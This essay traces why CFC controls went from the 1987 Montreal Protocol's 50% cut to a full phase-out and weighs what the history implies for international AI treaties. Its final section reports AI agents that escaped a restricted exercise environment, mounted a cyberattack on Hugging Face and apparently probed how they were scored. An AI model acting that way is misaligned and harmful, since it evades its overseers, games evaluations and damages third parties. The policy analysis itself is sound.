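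The surviving evidence therefore cannot show whether governments would have agreed to halve CFCs if nobody had noticed the hole. The Americans and their allies already wanted deep cuts by late 1986, so the answer depends largely on why the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union gave way between July and September 1987. American papers record their resistance, but a historian would need those governments' own papers to learn why it ended.

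### Theory, damage and money

The motive thesis, that governments acted on theory rather than observed damage, fits the decision to negotiate best. When governments passed the Vienna resolution, they had forecasts of ozone loss but no published report that the loss had begun.

The explanation that theory motivated the agreement also fits much of what happened in Washington in 1987, where the case for controls rested on forecasts of future deaths. But the government had a commercial motive as well. It wanted to spare American companies from facing controls alone, and those companies wanted their competitors to face the same limits. DuPont and Atochem took opposite sides, which forecasts of ozone loss do not explain.

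Observed damage probably did not motivate the decision to seek a treaty, but nobody has shown that it played no part in the 50% cut that governments accepted in Montreal. Benedick and Parson give good reasons to think that delegates did not base their arguments on the hole. But the hole may still have influenced governments by changing how much they trusted the forecasts, in which case both theory and observed damage contributed to the cut.

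## Why the controls were tightened after 1987

Historians still disagree about why governments accepted a 50% cut in 1987, but the evidence is better on why they soon replaced it with a complete phase-out. In June 1990, three years before the first cut was due, the parties agreed in London to stop making CFCs. By then scientists had explained the Antarctic hole and had found a smaller loss of ozone over Europe, North America and Asia.

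### The Ozone Trends Panel

Scientists found the smaller loss while checking Donald Heath's claim, based on satellite data, that ozone was falling worldwide by about 1% a year. NASA, NOAA and three other agencies, including UNEP, set up the Ozone Trends Panel in October 1986 to examine this claim and the British report of the hole. Robert Watson chaired the panel, and more than 100 scientists from 12 countries took part, according to NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988). They reanalysed nearly all the ozone measurements from satellites and ground stations, rather than only reviewing published papers.

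The panel corrected for the darkening of the satellite's reflecting plate by comparing the satellite record with readings from Dobson instruments on the ground. The corrected record showed that ozone between 53° north and 53° south fell by 2% to 3% in seven years, compared with about 7% at Heath's rate. The sun also went from the maximum to the minimum of its cycle in those years, which should have lowered ozone by 0.7% to 2% even without CFCs.

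The ground stations gave a firmer result. The panel removed the effects of the solar cycle and of a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator from the Dobson records for 1969 to 1986. Between 30° and 64° north, average ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% over the whole year, and by 2.3% to 6.2% for December to March. Models had predicted a winter loss of only 0.8% to 2.0% over nearly the same latitudes. The station records could not yet show a trend for the tropics, or for the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica.

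The panel released its main findings on 15 March 1988. It concluded that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the Antarctic hole, based on evidence that now included the 1987 aircraft measurements. It was more cautious about the northern loss, which it thought might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases. Benedick later told the Senate that CFCs and halons were by then implicated "beyond dispute", which is fair for Antarctica but overstates the panel's conclusion about the north.

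The loss of 2% or 3% over seventeen years was small, but it alarmed Benedick because it was larger than the models behind the Protocol had predicted. He inferred that their forecasts of future losses were probably too low as well.

### DuPont's two letters

DuPont's response shows how quickly the panel's findings changed minds. In February 1988, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked the company to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused. In his letter of 4 March, which the hostile case study *DU PONT* quotes in part, he stood by the company's 1975 promise to stop production if CFCs proved to be a danger to health, but he evidently did not think this had been proved yet.

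On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, DuPont called for a total phase-out. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the company now considered the 50% cut too weak to prevent serious damage. A second Los Angeles Times article reported that Heckert had written to senators again, citing the panel's findings as the reason, but had given no date for ending production.

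DuPont's factories, competitors and prospects for substitutes can hardly have changed in the twenty days between the two letters. The Senate had approved the Protocol on 14 March, but the vote was unanimous and largely expected. The panel's report was the main new information, and the company was well placed to judge it because one of its scientists, Mack McFarland, was on the panel.

DuPont had a commercial reason to accept a phase-out eventually, and the panel's findings largely determined when it did so. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product, according to Maxwell (1997), and few companies give up such a product because of a scientific report alone. But the Protocol was already shrinking the market for CFCs, and DuPont hoped to lead the market for their replacements.

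In April, 15 makers of foam food containers promised to stop using CFCs by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In September, EPA head Lee Thomas also cited the panel when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol, the Los Angeles Times reported. The European Community, which had resisted deep cuts until the summer of 1987, agreed in March 1989 to end CFC production by 2000. Two months later in Helsinki, governments from outside the Community endorsed the same date in a nonbinding declaration.

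### Why governments went from half to zero

The evidence about Antarctica also changed what a treaty needed to achieve. In 1987 the negotiators had wanted to limit future ozone loss. Once scientists had shown that chlorine caused the hole, the goal became to close it. By Benedick's figures, that meant reducing chlorine from about three parts per billion to two, the level at which the hole had opened. If governments only stabilised chlorine, the hole would reappear every spring indefinitely.

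A 50% cut would not even have stabilised CFC-12, and a return to the earlier level required far more. Suppose that CFC-12 had to fall by a third, in proportion to total chlorine. The atmosphere held about 9 million tonnes in 1987, so the target would be 6 million. With a lifetime of 100 years, and emissions that either stop completely or continue at a tenth of 450,000 tonnes a year, the time needed is:

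No emissions: 100 × ln(9 / 6) = 41 years

A tenth of emissions: 100 × ln[(9 − 4.5) / (6 − 4.5)] = 110 years

If a tenth of emissions continued, the amount of CFC-12 would eventually settle at 4.5 million tonnes (the 4.5 in the second line). That last tenth would delay the return by about seventy years. A government that wanted to close the ozone hole within a lifetime therefore had little reason to stop at a cut of 80% or 90%.

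### The review clause, London and Copenhagen

The 1987 text required regular reviews, which gave the parties a way to tighten the limits. Under Article 6, the parties had to convene expert panels at least a year before each review, starting with the one due in 1990.

Under Article 2, the parties could adjust the limits on any listed substance in response to what they learned. An adjustment required consensus or, if that failed, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, representing at least half of those parties' total consumption. The new limits would take effect six months after formal notice. Adding a substance still required an amendment.

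The experts reported in 1989, and the parties met in London in June 1990. They used an adjustment to phase out the CFCs and halons already on the list, and an amendment to add other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, the two solvents left out in 1987. They met again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The London and Copenhagen agreements both allowed exemptions for essential uses. The table gives the main limits for industrialised countries, which apply from 1 January unless noted.

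| Substance | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs | Halved from July 1998 | Ended by 2000 | Ended by 1996 |
| The three halons | Frozen from 1992 | Ended by 2000 | Ended by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Ended by 2000 | Ended by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Ended by 2005 | Ended by 1996 |
| HCFCs | No limit | No binding limit | Ended by 2030 |
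| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | No limit | No limit | Frozen from 1995 |

The 50% cut due in 1998, which Reagan's cabinet had fought over, never took effect in these countries because they had to end CFC production two and a half years earlier.

New measurements also preceded the Copenhagen agreement. According to a WMO chronology, an international assessment in 1991 found that ozone was declining all year round and everywhere except over the tropics. NOAA, citing the same assessment, reports that ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes was about 2 percentage points per decade faster in the 1980s than the average since 1970. Ozone over Antarctica fell to 110 Dobson units in the spring of 1991.

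In October 1991, DuPont again moved quickly in response to the new findings. It brought forward its dates for ending production to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Governments adopted the same dates in Copenhagen a year later. In January 1990, the company had testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects industry warnings of this kind. If the site quotes the testimony fairly, the company dropped its objection in less than two years.

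### Substitutes, trade rules and the fund

The faster timetable came partly from new science and partly from companies learning how to manage without CFCs. But substitutes cannot have prompted the decision of March 1988, because the important ones were not ready. Refrigerator makers were still waiting for DuPont to supply a new refrigerant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. They had also planned to meet a new American energy efficiency law by using better insulation made with CFCs. In August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that nobody had found alternatives as efficient and durable as the existing compounds. One industry representative hoped that governments would leave the 50% cut unchanged.

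AT&T and a small Florida company developed a replacement made from citrus fruit for CFC-113, a solvent used in the electronics industry. Nortel, IBM and Motorola changed their manufacturing so that they no longer needed CFCs. Benedick told the Senate that such solutions came much sooner and cost considerably less than people had predicted. This progress probably made governments more willing to move the phase-out date from 2000 to 1996. It explains the pace of the phase-out better than it explains why governments decided to have one.

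The trade rules and the fund mainly affected which countries joined. South Korea, whose exports the trade rules threatened, joined in 1992. China and India had done little to cause the problem and objected to paying for more expensive chemicals. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution.

In London the industrialised countries agreed to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face in giving up the chemicals. The Multilateral Fund would receive $160 million for its first three years, and up to $240 million if China and India joined the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

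The trade rules and the fund made it much less likely that growing consumption in China and India would offset cuts elsewhere, so it became more worthwhile for the United States and the European Community to end their own production. But the two measures cannot explain the decision itself, since the United States and the Community were already parties to the Protocol and neither received money from the fund.

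### Skin cancer under three versions of the treaty

*Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (Slaper, Velders and colleagues, *Nature*, 1996) assessed how much difference the later agreements made by comparing three cases: no restrictions, the Protocol as signed in 1987, and the Copenhagen terms.

For each case, the study used the production of ozone-depleting substances to calculate the loss of ozone, then the increase in ultraviolet radiation, and then the number of extra skin cancers. It based the relation between chlorine and ozone on trends that satellites recorded from 1979 to 1991, so the forecast included the observed losses, which the older models had underestimated. The results cover three types of skin cancer among white people in Europe and the United States and allow for the decades between exposure and disease.

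| Controls | Increase in skin cancer due to ozone loss | When |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 300% (a quadrupling) | By 2100, and still growing |
| 1987 terms | Up to 100% (a doubling) | By 2100, and still growing |
| Copenhagen terms | Almost 10% | At a peak around 2060 |

These figures allow a rough division of the credit for the year 2100:

Avoided by the 1987 terms: 300 − 100 = 200 percentage points

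Avoided by the later decisions: 100 minus at most 10 = 90 to 100 percentage points

Share due to the later decisions: about one third

About a third of the protection in 2100 came from decisions that governments made after scientists had observed serious ozone loss and explained the hole. The rest came from the 1987 terms, which governments adopted after scientists had reported the hole but before they had established its cause. The study does not count any protection from the spray-can bans of the 1970s, because those bans are already in place at the start of all three cases.

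The one-third figure understates what the later decisions achieved. The 1987 terms slowed the damage, but skin cancer would still have kept increasing after 2100, whereas under the Copenhagen terms it peaks and then declines. *Ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence*, which used an earlier version of the model, found no full recovery of the stratosphere even if every country had obeyed the London terms.

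The share of the credit that goes to the 1987 terms also depends on how fast CFC use would have grown without a treaty, which nobody can know. The faster the assumed growth, the larger that share.

Slaper and his colleagues found that uncertainty about how ultraviolet radiation causes cancer could make their totals ten times too high or too low. Comparisons between their three cases are more reliable than any single total, because such an error would shift all three in the same direction. Van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues (2013) make this point in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, which updated the work with better models of the atmosphere. They also estimated that ageing alone will double skin cancer in Europe and the United States by 2100. Ozone loss under the 1987 terms would have added to that increase.

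The 2013 study assumed that without the treaty, the stratosphere would contain nine parts per billion of chlorine by 2030, compared with 3.5 in 2000. It estimated that this would cause about two million extra cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, or 14% of the total. The study did not simulate the gradual build-up of chlorine, and tumours take decades to appear, so two million is probably closer to the eventual yearly toll of such chlorine levels than to the toll in 2030. With full compliance, the study projected that ozone loss and changes in cloud would add 30 to 40 cases per million people a year in western Europe at the peak. The 1996 study had given a range of 25 to 147.

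van Dijk and colleagues did not model the 1987 terms separately, so their study cannot revise the division between early and late decisions. The same is true of two much-quoted totals for the United States. Nigel (2015), in *The Montreal Protocol and Human Health*, gives 280 to 340 million skin cancers avoided among people born between 1890 and 2100, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives 443 million by 2100. Both credit the treaty as a whole.

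### In defence of a weak start

Defenders of the 1987 agreement can accept all of this and still argue that governments could tighten the controls so quickly only because they already had a treaty to tighten. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues call this approach "start and strengthen" in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*. Benedick told the Senate that the negotiators had designed the Protocol to change as scientists reduced the uncertainty.

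The London agreement is good evidence for this view, because the parties used both procedures at the same meeting. The adjustment to the controls on the CFCs and halons listed in 1987 took effect in March 1991 and bound every party. The amendment adding carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. If governments had waited until 1990 to adopt any treaty, the controls on every chemical would have had to go through a process at least as slow as the amendment's.

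The search for substitutes also began before the panel reported. Four months after the signing, and two months before the panel's findings, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. They already knew from the treaty that the market for CFCs would shrink. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC business, urged governments to ratify the Protocol faster and to start its assessment process at once, with the aim of a phase-out by the end of the century.

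The review clause explains how governments turned new evidence into binding limits within about two years, but they still needed the evidence. The clause allowed them to tighten the limits but did not require it. In 1990 they could have read the experts' reports and left the limits alone, and they might well have done so if the panel had found no ozone loss over their own countries. DuPont and the European Community had also committed to a phase-out before the first formal review.

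Starting with weak controls also did harm. Kauffman (1994), in *Global environmental politics*, suggested that praise for the Protocol's foresight may have been premature, since ozone loss was accelerating and spreading into the summer months. She noted that some observers blamed commercial interests and domestic politics for delays that might already have caused irreversible damage. Van Dijk and colleagues expect ozone loss to account for up to 4% of skin cancer in some regions around the middle of this century, even with full compliance. Much of that comes from CFCs released before 1987, which no later treaty could have removed from the atmosphere. The rest comes from CFCs that companies legally went on making while governments tightened the limits.

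## What the history supports in arguments about AI

Governments promised to halve their production of CFCs and, less than three years later, agreed to end it. People who worry about advanced AI often cite this as a precedent. Many fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and then be unable to control it. They want governments to limit the technology by treaty, and few treaties have a better reputation than the Montreal Protocol.

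The comparison between ozone and AI is at least five years old. The Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), a podcast episode from a group that campaigns on AI risk, drew lessons from ozone for climate change and "other global catastrophic risks". More recent writers mostly conclude either that states can agree to restrict a profitable technology, or that states act once they can see something going wrong. More sceptical writers conclude that states agree only when scientists agree and substitutes are available. Benedick's account of the treaty suggests another conclusion, that states will act on a theory before any harm occurs, but explicit examples of this in writing on AI are hard to find.

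### The hole, then the treaty

Most writers on AI tell the popular story, in which scientists found a hole and governments responded. According to the description of the Center for Humane Technology's 2025 podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity*, scientists discovered the hole in 1985, and two years later "representatives from all 198 UN member nations" met in Montreal to sign an agreement to phase out the chemicals. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987, and in the episode itself the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says that about 25 countries joined at first. The agreement they signed halved CFCs rather than phasing them out.

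*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to oversee advanced AI while governments halt other work on it, also describes governments agreeing to phase out CFCs after scientists discovered that the chemicals were creating the ozone hole. That fairly describes the London meeting of 1990, but not Montreal, where governments signed before they had seen the aircraft results.

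*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places harm even earlier. It describes ozone loss as a likely cause of rising skin cancer and the Protocol as the means of managing this externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it. The paper compares this with environmental damage from AI, such as emissions from the power stations that supply data centres. Ozone loss probably caused some cancers, but nobody had traced a case to it by 1987, so governments cannot have been reacting to observed cases.

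*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which studies the legal terms of past treaties, gives a more exact account. It explains that the Vienna Convention concentrated on research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Someone who wants an AI treaty could follow this model and seek an agreement to cooperate first, then limits. The Council of Europe already adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024, but it mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Framework conventions also do not lead to limits automatically. Governments had already argued over specific controls and had set a target date for a protocol when they adopted the Vienna Convention.

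### Restricting a profitable technology

The argument that people make most often can be set out like this:

1. In Montreal, governments agreed to limit gases that companies were making at a profit.
2. AI is profitable too, but this does not make an agreement impossible.
3. Therefore, governments could agree to limit AI.

The first statement is true, and it would still be true if governments had signed the Protocol in 1995 or if the ozone hole had never opened. Correcting the dates therefore does not weaken this argument.

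*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented a draft treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs, restrict AI research, and move advanced chips into facilities that an international agency could monitor. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He cited the Montreal Protocol, together with agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to show that such a treaty would not be absurd, which is about as much as these precedents support. He warned his audience not to conclude that it would be easy.

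Scher also pointed out that much more money is at stake in AI. He put the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the Protocol, and the value of the chip company Nvidia at $4 trillion. Nvidia's figure is 400 times larger, but a company's market value includes profits that investors expect many years from now. Scher roughly estimated that the AI industry is around thirty times the size of the CFC industry.

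The comparison with CFCs looks more favorable to an AI treaty when it comes to the number of producers. Solomon said in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of Your Undivided Attention, that about a dozen companies made CFCs. Scher estimated that only about three factories make the main component of advanced AI chips. In an essay published by Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote that the supply depends on three companies: Nvidia in the United States, which designs most of the leading chips; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them; and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines that TSMC uses. Inspectors could probably count these chips as reliably as governments counted tonnes of CFCs. Miotti doubts that this advantage will last, because better algorithms and smaller hardware could put dangerous systems within reach of much smaller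 groups.

AI companies also resemble the CFC companies in some ways. In 1986 the American CFC industry accepted international controls, partly because it feared that Congress or the courts would otherwise restrict American companies alone. The British peer Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Hunt saw no sign that the companies would arrange one themselves. Solomon was more pessimistic. She thought AI companies were looking at the enormous amounts of money they could make, and that only public pressure was likely to change this.

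The Protocol needed only 11 states to enter into force, provided they accounted for two thirds of world consumption. The trade rules and the fund later drew in most of the others. The mistake about 198 nations obscures this history, which would help the argument because a treaty on AI could also begin with a few countries. *MAGIC* describes how the United States and a small group of others might go first. But China stayed out of the ozone agreement until 1991, when it still used relatively few CFCs. It is now one of the leading developers of AI, so an AI treaty without it would leave out much more of the activity the treaty was meant to control.

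Parties to the ozone treaties can withdraw after four years, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that no state has ever done so. This is encouraging, but a country that left would have gained the right to make chemicals that other countries no longer wanted to buy, while one that left an AI treaty might hope to gain a lead in a technology that everyone wanted.

### Acting on theory alone

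For campaigners who want governments to limit AI before a disaster, the most useful argument would be this one:

1. Governments limited CFCs on the strength of a theory, before anyone had observed harm.
2. Scientists have a similar theory about the dangers of AI.
3. Therefore, governments can limit AI before it does harm.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life. Because their argument is about what the law requires of states, it does not depend on whether ozone diplomats showed foresight.

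Other writers who want early action choose different examples. Hunt credits Britain with regulating powerful technologies before they fully materialised, and cites its 1990s standards for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). By then, doctors had been delivering babies conceived through IVF for more than ten years. Hunt and Miotti both cite weapons treaties, but chemical and nuclear weapons had killed many thousands of people before states agreed to restrict them. Supporters of early action evidently have few good precedents, so one might expect them to use the Protocol more.

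The record supports only the weaker claim that governments signed the Protocol before scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole or traced any disease to ozone loss. Governments had known of the hole for more than two years by then. The American spray-can ban of 1978 is a much better example of acting on theory, but it was cheap, covered only one use of CFCs, and followed a change that consumers had already begun. Solomon remembers a campaign urging people to "get on the stick to save the ozone layer", meaning to switch to stick deodorant. She told the podcast that she did not know whether anything would have happened on ozone if the public had not changed its habits. The ban therefore shows that a government may adopt a cheap, partial restriction because of a theory, but it is weak evidence that many governments would adopt an expensive one.

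Druzin and colleagues distinguish three states of scientific knowledge about a risk: scientists may agree that it exists, accept that it is possible but not know how likely it is, or disagree about whether it exists at all. CFCs in 1978 belonged in the second group, since chemists broadly accepted that chlorine would destroy ozone but argued about how much. The three lawyers put human extinction by AI in the third group, for which the ozone measures are no precedent.

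The same history is more persuasive as evidence that waiting for measured harm would have been a mistake. If American regulators had waited for a measured loss of ozone before banning CFC sprays, as some critics wanted, they would have done nothing until at least 1984. Someone who wants early limits on AI can make this argument without claiming that governments are good at acting early, but they would still have to show that harm from AI would also be hard to notice in time or to reverse. Druzin and his colleagues argue that the harm would be irreversible, because people who had lost control of a hostile superintelligence would have no way to correct the error.

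### Warning shots

In writing on AI policy, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger visible to the public and to governments. For many writers, the ozone hole is the model:

1. Governments agreed to limit CFCs after they learned of the ozone hole.
2. They agreed because of the hole.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently visible AI failure would lead governments to agree on limits.

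The Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI* takes a version of this from Solomon, who thinks people act on a crisis when it is personal, perceptible and practical. Ozone loss was personal because people fear cancer, and perceptible because anyone could see Antarctic ozone falling on a graph. It was practical because companies could use other chemicals.

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War and the United Nations the Second. He then mentions the Protocol as a case in which states acted swiftly, but doesn't make clear whether he thinks the ozone hole was the crisis. The treaty was swift if measured from the British paper of 1985, but it came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

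The first premise is true, but historians have not settled the second. The negotiators' papers hardly mention the ozone hole, though one delegate thought pictures of it had stayed in everyone's minds. The hole could also have mattered without appearing in those papers, because Solomon thinks it made chemical companies realise that courts might one day hold them liable for damage to people's health. This is plausible, but she offered no documents to support it, and the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty to the end despite facing the same risk.

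Even if the ozone hole did cause the agreement, Solomon's own account suggests that a forecast could also persuade people to act. Americans gave up spray cans in the 1970s because of a forecast that she remembers as a loss of about 5% of ozone in a hundred years. Nobody could perceive that loss, yet she credits the public's response with breaking the deadlock.

The better evidence that governments respond to new findings comes from 1988. DuPont reversed its position nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, and governments agreed on a phase-out two years later. The panel had found an ozone loss of 2% or 3% over seventeen years, which nobody could see without statistics. The finding seems to have been persuasive because a large group of scientists had checked the measurements, because the loss was over the countries that made most of the CFCs, and because it was larger than the models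 had predicted. Governments also already had a treaty that they could tighten. If AI follows this pattern, a careful investigation of a modest failure could have more effect than a dramatic failure that nobody can explain.

A visible disaster can also lead to an agreement that does not limit what caused it. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months. These oblige countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents and to help one another after them, but neither limits the building or running of reactors. Governments may find it easier to agree to share information about a danger than to restrict an industry.

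People can also misread a warning, as NASA scientists did when they first doubted their satellite's low ozone readings. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises a similar worry about AI. Its writer once assumed that some alarming event would prompt politicians to act in time, but no longer takes this for granted. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", so he evidently thinks they have already had at least one.

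### Consensus and substitutes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives three reasons for the Protocol's success: clear scientific consensus on the risks, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It thinks that similar arrangements could help with AI, but also that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of organisation and has more immediate effects on competition. A sceptic could turn these reasons into an argument against expecting a treaty:

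1. Governments could agree on ozone only because scientists agreed and substitutes were ready.
2. On AI, scientists disagree and there is no substitute.
3. Therefore, governments will not agree on AI until this changes.

The first premise fits the 1990 London agreement much better than the 1987 Montreal one. In 1987 scientists agreed that CFCs were a hazard, but not on how much ozone the world would lose or what was causing the hole. The important substitutes were not ready either. Solomon called it an "urban myth" that companies already had them "in their back pocket", although she thought it helped that other options existed. The economic arrangements were also incomplete, because the 1987 text gave developing countries a ten-year delay but governments agreed on the fund only in London.

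The order of events matters because the treaty helped produce some of the conditions that supposedly made it possible. *Climate action whose time is here*, an October 2026 New Indian Express article about the treaty's later work on climate, argues that binding schedules gave industry the confidence to invest. Governments could therefore reach a first, limited agreement without complete consensus or finished substitutes, though they might not have agreed to end CFC production without them.

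A single success cannot show that any condition is necessary. Chesterman points out that consensus is not sufficient either. Scientists largely agree about climate change, but governments still find it difficult to act.

The second premise, about AI, is closer to the truth. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects a "fast takeoff", a very rapid increase in what AI can do. By contrast, Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Academy's lowest and highest estimates of ozone loss, 2% and 16.5%, referred to the same process, whereas people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether the process in question will take place.

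It is also unclear what a substitute would be. Several proposals would forbid only superintelligence and let companies go on making ordinary AI products, and Hunt believes that Britain could do this without giving up growth. This is somewhat like banning CFCs and keeping refrigerators. But customers want a refrigerator to keep things cold, and it can do that just as well with a different gas. In AI, as Scher noted, more powerful systems are also more dangerous, and customers pay for the power. The comparison therefore holds for tasks that a limited system can do, but not for those that only a superintelligence could do, which are the reason companies want to build one.

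Hunt describes a call in late 2025 by scientists, policymakers and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that companies can develop it safely, so disagreement among scientists would be a reason to keep the ban. The 1978 spray-can rule was slightly similar, since the Food and Drug Administration promised to withdraw it if research showed that CFCs were harmless. But the agency had started with good evidence of a hazard, and it did not ask industry to prove safety before it would consider any evidence.

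### The sceptic's objection

Someone who accepts all the corrected dates can still object that ozone was a different kind of problem from AI. Anyone with the right instrument can measure ozone, and stations had recorded it for decades. Chemists had measured in the laboratory how fast chlorine and ozone react. The American Chemical Society objected that the 1978 spray-can ban rested on an unverified projection, but the government at least had a numerical forecast that other scientists could check.

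Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence in this way. Loss of control has no unit of measurement, and much of the argument that it is a risk rests on thought experiments. Druzin and his colleagues discuss a well-known one in which an AI told to make paper clips turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. During the debate on a California AI bill in 2024, the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that the bill would force companies into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The complaint resembles the one from 1978, but supporters of the AI bill had no comparable forecast to cite. In 1987 White House economists could compare the benefits of a CFC treaty with its costs, because they had estimates of how many deaths a given loss of ozone would cause.

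The best reply is that governments learned less from the measurements and laboratory work than the sceptic supposes. The Academy's forecast of eventual ozone loss fell by at least three quarters between 1979 and 1984, while the loss over Antarctica was growing. The models had left out the reaction that mattered most there. Governments that relied on measurements had been looking at the wrong place and season, and from the well-tested theory they could conclude only that CFCs were dangerous. On this view, a government that restricts AI without a reliable estimate of the risk would be in a similar position to governments in 1987.

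This reply is good but incomplete. The 1974 theory was wrong about the size of the danger, but it correctly identified an element that destroys ozone, as experiments had confirmed. No experiment has shown that a superintelligence would escape human control, so the strongest part of the objection still applies to claims about extinction. It is weaker against claims about current AI systems, because people can test these systems and count how often they do things they were told not to do.

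A treaty also needs something to limit, and this does not have to be the harm itself. The Protocol limits tonnes of CFCs, not Dobson units. Scher's draft treaty counts chips and the computing power used in training, which inspectors could measure. The trouble is that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone in any year, given the same conditions, while a chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Suppose that the same chips can do twice as much effective training each year because of better algorithms, and that a treaty halves the computing power available:

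After one year: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the level before the treaty

After three years: 0.5 × 2³ = 4.0, or four times that level

The actual rate of improvement may differ, but any steady improvement would eventually undo a fixed limit on chips. Scher would therefore ban much AI research as well. He admits that inspectors would find this ban very hard to verify, and calls it one of the plan's weak points. The 1987 agreement did not restrict research, and in fact governments wanted chemists to find substitutes.

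### One success among many treaties

All these arguments rely heavily on one treaty. Meer's *I asked ChatGPT whether humanity should regulate AI* groups the Protocol with the Geneva Conventions and the Paris Agreement as responses to shared threats. It also notes that a database of international environmental agreements lists more than 3,000, and that countries have been better at making agreements than keeping them.

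Writers on AI do not choose the Protocol at random from this list. They choose it because it worked, which makes it much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that an optimist thinks governments succeed in restraining a dangerous technology half the time, and a pessimist thinks they succeed one time in ten. If someone picks one past attempt at random and it turns out to be a success, the evidence favours the optimist:

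0.5 / 0.1 = 5 to 1

But suppose instead that someone looks through 20 independent attempts until they find a success. Both people would expect there to be at least one:

Optimist: 1 − 0.5²⁰ = more than 0.999

Pessimist: 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The success now favours the optimist by only about 1.14 to 1. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many past cases are comparable with AI. Still, an example chosen for its success is weak evidence of how often success happens. There is also a bias in the other direction. The New Indian Express observes that the disasters treaties prevent never become news, so people may forget successful agreements more easily than failed ones.

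As a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol disproves both the claim that states never restrict a profitable industry and the claim that they always wait for proof of the cause. One case can't show how likely governments are to restrict a profitable industry again, or to act again before the cause is proven.

### AI in late 2026

By September 1987, the warning sign of ozone depletion was unmistakable, and its cause was probable but not established. Nobody had yet identified anyone harmed by it. The evidence about AI has reached a different stage, partly because of events in 2026.

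According to Common Dreams, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's systems broke out of a restricted environment during an exercise and worked with many other AI agents to mount a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. The attack went on for days, and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other hacking incidents.

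OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the attack in August. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the exercise was being scored. The cause of the attack was in one respect easier to investigate than the cause of the ozone hole, because the agents had left messages and files that people could read, whereas scientists had to fly instruments into the Antarctic stratosphere.

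| | Ozone, September 1987 | AI, early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Severe ozone loss over Antarctica each spring | AI agents took serious actions that nobody had authorised |
| Established cause | Chlorine was the leading explanation, but the decisive measurements were not yet public | Investigators could trace what the agents did, but experts disagree about what it means for more capable systems |
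| Actual harm | No illness traced to ozone loss | Attacks on real computer systems, but nothing like the mass deaths that campaigners fear |

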